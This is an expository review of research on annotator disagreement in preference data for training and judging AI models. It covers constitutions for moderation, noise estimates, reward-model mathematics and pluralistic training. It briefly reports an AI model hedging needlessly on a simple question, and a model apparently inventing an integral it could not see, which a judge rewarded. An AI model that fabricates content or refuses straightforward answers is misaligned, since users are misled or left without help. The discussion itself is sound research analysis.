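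Language models may be able to follow longer rules than people can. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this on the moderation of chatbot conversations. For each category of harm, they wrote what they call a constitution, though it is far more specific than Anthropic's. Each contains required elements, decision steps, exceptions and worked examples, and the one for harassment is over 300 lines long. When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, the team looked for the gap in the constitution that had allowed the disagreement, and an AI drafted a correction for a person to review.

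On real ChatGPT conversations, the long documents reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. The largest reduction was between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on harassing intent, where they disagreed about 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the long document. Other reductions were much smaller. On hateful content, for example, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000. Few of these conversations are harmful, so even with just the paragraph, the models in both comparisons agreed on at least 97.7% of them.

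Berlin and Swanda also compared people with models on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used in safety tests. Three people and three models read the same long documents and judged whether the user intended harm. The figures are the number of conversations per 1,000 in which the three people, or the three models, did not all agree.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
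|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For non-violent crime, the people split on 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on 33. Berlin and Swanda argue that a person cannot keep documents of this length in mind. Their error analysis suggests that people also split because they often filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged every category separately. Asking about one category at a time might prevent that mistake without shortening the rules. Röttger and colleagues' annotators, who had only one category to judge, applied detailed guidelines fairly consistently.

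Three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. The document's 300 lines of rules did not settle how suspicious to be of users, which is a question of values, so a person could decide these cases only by bringing in an outside view.

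This evidence concerns moderation labels, and Berlin and Swanda did not train a reward model on them. Both work for Cisco's AI security business, which has a commercial interest in automated moderation. They also withhold the documents because these describe harmful behavior in detail. The precaution is reasonable, but it gives up an advantage that Röttger and colleagues claim for prescriptive annotation, which is that outsiders can read and challenge the standard.

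### What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

One statistical reason to favor clear preferences is that they take fewer labels to identify. When people split 95–5, a single label usually identifies the majority's choice, but doing so as reliably for a 60–40 split takes dozens.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a related result about regret, the reward lost by picking the response that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one:

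regret ≤ c × (squared error)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

The squared error is that of the learned reward model, c is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer prompts have preferences near 50–50. If the squared error is 0.001, the bound, ignoring c, is 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. When the best response wins by a wide margin, small errors in the scores rarely change which response ranks first.

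The theorem assumes that one true reward function exists and that labels reflect it. If a developer's guidelines turn a 60–40 split into 95–5, the reward model will be easier to train, but it will learn the guidelines' standard. Whether that is an improvement depends on the guidelines.

The most cited practical evidence is that cleaning preference data improves reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

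These results are weaker evidence about human disagreement than they seem. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labeled into the first, smaller stage of their project. The 12 million unchecked pairs came from the second stage, so language models or other automatic methods had labeled them. The unchecked pairs didn't help, which is evidence against careless automatic labeling but not against keeping the labels of people who disagree.

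A smaller experiment addresses the question more directly. It started with a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had checked in three different ways.

| What annotators had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking procedure | 74.2 |

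Guidelines for each pair helped, but the largest gain came with the tools and the full procedure. Annotators could then look up facts and have a language model run code, so many labels may have improved because annotators found the correct answer to questions that have one. Liu and colleagues classify about three-quarters of their pairs as objective.

The project offers little evidence about subjective pairs. When annotators couldn't decide which response was better, the team discarded the pair. Liu and colleagues report that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues, such as text formatting. This is plausible, because if half the labels favor short answers and half favor long ones, length cancels out and the model may learn some incidental difference instead. But they give no figures, call the finding under-studied, and acknowledge that their procedure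 may fail to capture minority preferences.

The benchmarks could hide such a loss, since Liu and colleagues observe that most of the test pairs they reviewed have a clear winner. One result does support their method, from a benchmark of votes by ordinary chatbot users who had not read any of the project's guidelines. Their main model predicted 77.3% of those preferences, while none of the earlier open reward models they tested exceeded 64.2%.

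### Estimates of noise in preference data

If much of the disagreement in preference data were error, the case for convergence would be stronger. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give some alarming estimates:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
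| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The noise estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags improbable ones. Nobody asked the annotators what they had meant or collected a second opinion. An honest minority preference can look as improbable as a misclick, and Pan and colleagues include subjective judgment among the causes of noise. An unknown share of what they count as noise is therefore valid disagreement. In 2024 and 2025, studies of repeated labels found that many split preferences are not noise.

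The flagged labels may not be disputed. Pan and colleagues' reward models score each response without comparing it to the alternative. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they split each comparison into a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabeled, even if everyone agreed about the comparison. If a model couldn't predict the labels at all, its predictions would differ from about half of them, and the estimate for SHP is close to that. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings of individual responses, which don't have this problem.

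Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore, which would be 39% of the labels on HH-RLHF. They tested the method only on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping some labels at random. The tests show that the method can cope with artificial errors, but they can't show how it affects a consistent minority.

### One assistant, one behavior

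Suppose a user asks about a mild headache. Response A answers the question directly, and response B adds advice to see a doctor. Of 100 annotators, 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. An assistant that everybody shares will need some policy for such questions, but the mathematics of training shows that this is not a reason to make the annotators agree first.

A reward model fits the split best when its probability for A is 0.6. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores is then the logarithm of the odds:

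r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Developers next train the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way. The penalty is a KL divergence multiplied by a strength β. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and p is the new probability of A, the training maximizes

p × (r_A − r_B) − β × [p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

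At the maximum, the slope with respect to p is zero, so

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (r_A − r_B) / β

and the odds of A are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the assistant reproduces the annotators' 60–40 split. With β = 0.1 they are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The same formula gives the share of A for other splits:

| Penalty strength β | Annotators 51–49 | Annotators 60–40 | Annotators 90–10 |
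|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant almost always gives the majority's choice, even though the labels never converged. Pan and colleagues set β to 0.001 in their own training run. In theory, that value would turn a 60–40 split into extremely high odds in favor of the majority's choice, but their training lasted only 20 steps and would not have reached that point. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so values from different projects are not directly comparable.

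The argument is therefore right that one assistant usually ends up with one behavior, but if anything, this removes a reason for convergent labels. Convergent labels can still change which behavior the assistant learns. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to favor advice to see a doctor, and 95% of them now choose B. The gap becomes ln 19, or about 2.9, in B's favor, and the assistant learns to give the advice. A developer who believes that the majority is underestimating a medical risk has a good reason to want this, because B is safer. That reason would hold even if the assistant had already been consistent.

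Labels converge when annotators treat similar cases alike, but this is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistent behavior, in which the assistant treats similar cases alike. With β = 1, even when annotators split 95–5, the assistant gives the minority's response one time in 20. Berlin and Swanda likewise warn that the same model, with the same rules, may label a borderline conversation differently from one run to the next.

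Split labels can cause inconsistent behavior when each pair has only one label and different annotators cover different topics, which is common. Suppose Ana labels the questions about headaches and Carla labels those about back pain. If Ana prefers direct answers and Carla prefers medical caution, the assistant may learn to treat the two complaints differently for no medical reason. A shared rule would prevent this, but so would assigning annotators to topics at random or collecting several labels per pair, and neither of those requires Ana or Carla to change their minds.

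An assistant can also have one consistent behavior without giving everyone the same response. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, giving everyone A means 60% get the response they prefer, while picking A at random 60% of the time lowers that to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An assistant that knows which response each user prefers could satisfy all of them, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. In more recent experiments, researchers keep every annotator's ratings in training. A model that adapts in this way might be welcome in the headache example, but in the bomb example the developer will want one answer whatever the user prefers.

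### Agreement on a bad rule

If all annotators apply a bad rule correctly, their labels will converge and the assistant will learn the rule's mistake. InstructGPT may be an example. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward humility about what can be known, and the finished model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. When it was asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that too many factors were involved to say, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame. If they are right, perfect agreement among the annotators would have made the hedging worse.

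In the same project, OpenAI also changed its labeling rule. Annotators put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about these. They could have agreed completely under either rule, so OpenAI could not have used annotator agreement to choose between the two.

Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing the standard is a separate problem, and they warn that the process may ignore minority views if marginalized people have no part in it. They argue that a written rule at least lets people see the choice and object to it, whereas a majority vote among annotators with vague instructions hides it. This is an advantage only if the developer publishes the rule its annotators use.

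Developers can use descriptive labels to test a rule. They show people who have never read the rule pairs of responses, one that follows it and one that breaks it, and ask which they would rather receive. If most people choose the response that breaks the rule, the rule may be a mistake, like the one about humility. Or the rule may protect someone the raters weren't thinking of, such as the people near a bomb. To tell which, developers need to know why the raters chose as they did, as well as how many chose each response.

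## 2024 to 2025: what split preference labels contain and what reward models do with them

Until 2024, outsiders could rarely study why annotators preferred different responses from an assistant, because public preference datasets either had one annotator per pair or published only a combined label from several. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two datasets of the second kind and examined the pairs on which annotators disagreed. They also tested how reward models and automatic graders treat those pairs.

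### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in a relevant field and two are ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator marked one response as clearly or slightly better, or called a tie. About 26% of the judgments were ties. Ai2 built the dataset to train a program that decides which pairs to send to people and which to a language model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) also suggests using it to study disagreement.

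Annotators for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset rated each response separately on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. The original release contains little of the annotators' disagreement because Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used only the three annotations that agreed most and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points. That last step removed about 10% of the samples. Together with the other quality checks, it removed about half of the annotations.

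In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues give the example of a response rated 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Its average is 0.8, but the three closest ratings average 0. The 4 may well be a mistake, but keeping only the three closest ratings also removes real disagreement. If five people rate a response 0, 1, 1, 4 and 4, only 0, 1 and 1 remain. The average falls from 2 to 0.67, and nothing in the data shows that two of the five thought the response excellent.

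Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 and then to 0.79. According to the slides, the first rise came from making sure annotators interpreted the guidelines correctly. The paper also lists other steps, including keeping the three closest annotations and removing people who often disagreed with others. Those steps raise kappa even if no annotator changes their mind, so it is unclear how much the guidelines made people converge.

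A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model scored 66.1% when the team trained it on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts and responses from stronger models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing disagreement. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the differences they removed may reflect individual preferences. Three of them, including Wang, later worked on *Diverging Preferences*, which restored the missing annotations.

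### How often annotators split

Zhang and colleagues count a preference as split if annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. For HelpSteer2, they derived preferences from the helpfulness ratings, counting a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a clear one. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are split.

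Some of these splits are mild, such as when three people clearly prefer one response and a fourth slightly prefers the other. Pairs on which annotators clearly preferred opposite responses are less common, making up 74 of 500 test pairs in MultiPref (15%) and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2 (12%).

Random error could produce splits at similar rates. Suppose one response in every pair is truly better and each annotator independently picks it 90% of the time. Ignoring ties, four annotators would disagree on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and three would disagree on 27%. The frequency of splits is therefore poor evidence about their cause. MultiPref's higher rate may also be partly due to its larger panels.

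### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen split pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other imitates its screen | 20% | 22% |
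| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A comparison of two kinds of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one more technical | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
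| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in the responses | Two algorithms, both meant for a different problem | 14% | 24% |

The frequencies depend heavily on the prompts. Over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, while MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. This difference probably explains why two of the refusal categories are empty for HelpSteer2. The samples are also small, and even with 100 pairs, a figure of 14% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

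Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa, which here counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts overlapping sets as partial agreement was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. By the convention in computational linguistics, only the MultiPref alpha is high enough to support even tentative conclusions.

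Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% of the split pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One annotator may miss such an error, and another may notice it but consider it minor. These percentages don't estimate how many labels were wrong, because no category covers an annotator's own carelessness. If someone misclicks on a pair with a long and a short response, a researcher will probably attribute the disagreement to length. Unlike VariErr's team, Zhang and colleagues did not ask annotators to recheck their labels.

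In the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements arise from factors such as response style and underspecified prompts, not from simple noise. Their examples make this plausible, but they categorized only pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on. Responses in pairs that annotators agree on also differ in length and format. The causal claim would be stronger if such differences were less common in those pairs.

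### What ordinary reward models do with split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained some on majority labels and others on every annotator's label as a separate example. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the models' scores for each pair of responses into a probability. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean that it scored both responses in every pair equally.

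| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Split | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Split, with clear preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were less decisive about ties, but they scored split pairs much like agreed ones. Training on all labels didn't fix this. On MultiPref, it lowered the average score for split pairs to 0.66, which is reasonable when annotators divide three to one, but it lowered the average for agreed pairs just as much, to 0.67, which is too low. The model had become less confident in general without learning which pairs divide people. Label smoothing has the same limitation.

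Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small gap between two scores identifies split pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Every model with a single score per response did slightly worse than guessing, with values from 0.40 to 0.49.

The lowest value, 0.40 on MultiPref, belongs to Nemotron, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Because that is well below 0.5, Nemotron's scores contain some information about disagreement, but in the opposite direction. Treating large score gaps as the sign of a split would have given 0.60. Perhaps responses that differ a lot give people more to disagree about and lead the model to score them further apart.

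### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A small gap between two scores has two possible meanings. Annotators may find the responses about equally good, or they may have strong preferences that cancel out. A distributional reward model can represent the difference because it predicts a spread of scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reward for response A follows a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and the model predicts both numbers from the text. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve too:

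r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is the mean of the difference and the second is its variance. The formula includes the correlation ρ because a person who likes one of two similar responses will tend to like the other. During training, the team set ρ to the share of annotators who judged the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Training works in three steps:

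1. Divide the possible differences into labels. Between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything higher is a clear preference for A. The same boundaries with a minus sign apply to B.
2. Take the area under the curve in each range as the predicted share of annotators who would choose that label.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the KL divergence between the predicted shares and the annotators' actual labels.

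Take the headache question again, where only response B adds advice to see a doctor. Suppose the model puts A's mean 0.5 above B's, and ρ is zero. The predicted labels depend on the standard deviations:

| Standard deviation of each reward | B clearly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 8% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 24% |

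Almost nobody prefers B in the first row, but about a quarter of annotators do in the second, some of them strongly. A model with one score per response would have the same gap of 0.5 in both.

To rank responses, the team compares only the means. To look for splits, it calculates

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and treats low values as a sign of disagreement. It chose the weight λ using 500 other pairs. With λ = 1, the headache pair scores 0 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

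Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a mean-and-variance model in 2023 but trained it only on which response won. The loss then depends on the gap between the means divided by the combined standard deviation. That ratio stays the same if the gap and the standard deviation both double, so a 60–40 vote could come from a small gap with a narrow spread or a large gap with a wide one. Labels for ties and strength of preference help separate these cases because the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale.

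For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-way classifier to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is 0.25 if half the annotators would choose 1 and half would choose 5, and 0 if all would choose 3.

| Model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
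|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Accuracy here is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicts correctly, so no model can reach 100% when annotators disagree. The new model was as accurate as the best ordinary ones, so learning the spread of preferences didn't make it worse at ranking responses.

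The new model detects splits only modestly well. Suppose a developer uses it to flag a tenth of MultiPref's pairs as probably split. If its scores for split and other pairs form two equally wide bell curves, about 57% of the flagged pairs will be split, compared with 39% of all pairs, and about 85% of split pairs will go unflagged. With about 500 test pairs, an AUROC near 0.6 also has a margin of error of at least 0.05. The difference on HelpSteer2 between the two mean-and-variance models, 0.58 and 0.57, is well within that margin.

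The five-way classifier detected splits best on HelpSteer2, but it requires ratings of individual responses, and those can vary between annotators even when their preferences don't. If half the annotators are strict and rate both responses 1, and the other half are generous and rate both 5, the classifier will treat the responses as highly divisive even though nobody prefers either one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers use such models to find split pairs, then remove those pairs or handle them separately in training. This would be cheaper than hiring several annotators for every pair. They did not train an assistant this way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) later used MultiPref's individual labels for its reward models.

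### Language models as judges

Developers often test assistants by having a language model compare their responses. Zhang and colleagues gave MultiPref's pairs to such a judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. It picked a winner in 74% of split pairs and 73% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner less often in split pairs (57%) than in agreed ones (65%).

Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a split pair a tie. Whether it should depends on what the test is for. If three out of four people prefer a response, choosing it is a sensible way to predict what most users would like. But a benchmark that scores the majority choice as correct counts a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one, and an assistant can lose points for following a policy that many people support.

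When one response in a split pair complied with a request from Anthropic's harmlessness data and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually favored one that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses). A refusal usually lost if it clearly stated that the assistant could not comply at all (22% wins, 71% losses). Even refusals that criticized the user's request or values won 65% of the time. Length may explain some of these preferences, since a refusal that offers advice is longer than one that only declines.

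The team also used ambiguous prompts from another dataset, CocoNot. A judge scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.9. Zhang and colleagues call this a bias because they consider both strategies valid. They didn't ask people to score the same responses, so the judge's scores may reflect what users prefer.

Finally, they used the five-way classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots. They ran it on responses from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest average scores. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five. They did not read a random sample of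 prompts for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much better than chance the classifier was at finding divisive prompts.

One of the three most divisive prompts has little to do with differing values. A user posted a link to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. One model thanked the user for the image, then stated an integral and solved it. The judge gave it 8 out of 10. Another model said it could not view images and asked the user to type the integral, and the judge gave it 3. Unless the first model could open the link, it made the integral up, and the judge scored the invented answer higher.

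Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks include only items on which people largely agree. Basile and colleagues had objected to a similar proposal because it hides how difficult a task is. Zhang and colleagues' proposal has a different purpose, since it would remove items on which developers can reasonably choose different behavior. But an assistant's policy matters most on these items, so a developer would still need to test them separately against its own policy.

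### Using recorded disagreement to apply a consistent policy

Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may respond to disagreement with one consistent policy instead of having the assistant give each user a different answer. The assistant could refuse whenever anyone thinks complying is unsafe, for example, or ask for clarification whenever people read a prompt differently. The results about judges therefore matter for the argument over convergent labels.

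A developer can apply such a policy only with a record of the disagreement. Suppose three annotators prefer the response that suggests ideas for the video game about overthrowing the government, and the fourth prefers the refusal because the request seems dangerous. The majority label teaches the assistant to comply. Under the cautious policy it should refuse, but the developer can only know this from the fourth annotator's label. Here, unaggregated labels help the developer produce consistent behavior without the annotators having to agree first.

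The cautious policy is hard to apply uniformly, however, because the outcome depends on how many people the developer asks. If 5% of the population would consider a response unsafe, a panel of four will include at least one such person 19% of the time, and a panel of 100 will 99% of the time. With four annotators per prompt, two equally controversial requests could easily get opposite treatment. A rule based on a share, such as refusing when at least 10% of people object, would be more stable, but estimating that share takes far more than four labels per prompt.

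## 2025 to 2026: training assistants on preference data that keeps disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score preferences that annotators split on much like those they agreed on, but they didn't train an assistant on the data. From late 2025, other researchers did train assistants on data that kept annotators' disagreement. Others asked whether the assumptions behind such training about what the labels mean are correct.

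### Five training sets from the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, or about three per response. Annotators disagreed on the exact rating for about 85% of the responses.

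The team turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and trained seven language models on each. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and all were "uncensored" versions that readily produce offensive text. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred response was the one rated less toxic.

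| Training set | What it keeps | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every annotator's rating | −0.242 |
| Average | One rounded mean per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random selection | One annotator's rating per response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The changes are measured relative to the same models before this training, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored toxicity. On 50 sample responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on average.

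Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information, because keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The result for averaging doesn't fit that explanation well. Averaging also discards disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 both become 3. Yet it achieved 95% of the reduction, and the team describes it as comparable to keeping all the ratings.

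Averaging keeps some information about intensity. If three annotators rate a response's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so one strong objection raises the average without changing the majority rating. Another of the team's experiments suggests that intensity matters. When the team kept all the ratings but merged the five-point scale into three points, toxicity fell by 0.225 instead of 0.242. When they merged it into two points and dropped the neutral ratings, toxicity fell by 0.198. That is still a larger reduction than majority voting produced on the full scale, so intensity is probably not the whole explanation.

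Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because, with about three annotators and five possible ratings, there is often no most common rating, and the label is then picked at random. If annotators spread their ratings evenly over the scale, all three would differ 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but ties may explain why the majority vote did hardly better than a single annotator's rating. A median would avoid the problem (the median of 2, 4 and 5 is 4), but the team did not try one.

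The training sets also differed in size. One held all 5,475 judgments, while three of the others had one label for each of the 1,761 responses. The full-consensus set kept only about 15% of the responses, so the model trained on it may have done badly because it had too little data. Training on random samples of the same size would have separated the effect of size from the effect of agreement, but the team didn't do this.

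Even with equal sets, the experiment would not settle the argument over convergent labels. That argument is about consistent behavior, and the team did not test whether the trained models treat similar requests alike. The experiment also can't show whether training preserves minority views, because success was defined as lower toxicity regardless of which ratings the model learned from. The results do support collecting several graded ratings per response and using all of them, either separately or as an average.

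The team also trained models on the ratings of particular groups, with equal numbers of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White participants' instead of Black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 0.05. These effects were smaller than the difference between averaging and voting. Among the annotators themselves, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses 18% less toxic, which misinterprets the odds ratio.

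### Asking what is acceptable

Suppose again that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a direct answer about a headache and 40 prefer one that adds advice to see a doctor. All 100 might find both answers acceptable, or the 40 might think the direct answer is dangerous. If annotators have to choose one answer, the labels are the same in both cases. But a developer would want to know which case is true, because either answer will do in the first, while a large minority objects to the majority's choice in the second.

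Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, therefore asked people which responses they would accept. They took 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions and had language models write three responses to each. For each prompt, three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each response was acceptable and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none. Chua and colleagues illustrate why several answers might be acceptable with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined other territories to form Malaysia.

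On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues argue that training toward a single winner would discard the other responses that met the same standard.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", each response would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses that a majority accepted.

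| Responses acceptable to a majority | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected from independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | 85 | 86 |
| One | 21 | 18 |
| None | 1 | 2 |

The participants surely did not answer at random, but random answers would have produced much the same count. The count mostly reflects the participants' leniency, which the instructions may have encouraged by stating that there was no single correct answer.

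The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had good grounds for accepting different responses. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted some practical advice. Two also accepted a response because it explained the tension between the national language and business habits.

Three judgments per prompt are too few to establish what most people would accept, and such small panels produce many ties. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most acceptances, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. They report that the response in position A won on 57 prompts and the one in position B on 36, but B had more acceptances overall (220 against 212), so tie-breaking probably explains much of A's lead.

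Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. An ordinary reward model scores every response, so two widely accepted responses can get similar scores. The loss Chua and colleagues describe would mostly occur later, when training with a weak penalty turns a small gap in scores into a near certainty that the assistant gives one answer. A drawback of acceptability judgments is that they don't record preferences between accepted answers, which may be strong.

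Such judgments could also help a developer who wants one consistent policy. If nearly everyone accepts a particular response, the developer can train the assistant to give it without overriding many people, even if people disagree about which response is best.

### Anchors for the spread of rewards

Preference pairs alone can't determine the rewards in a mean-and-variance model, because doubling every mean and standard deviation, or adding the same number to every mean, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale with labels for ties and for strength of preference, which many datasets lack.

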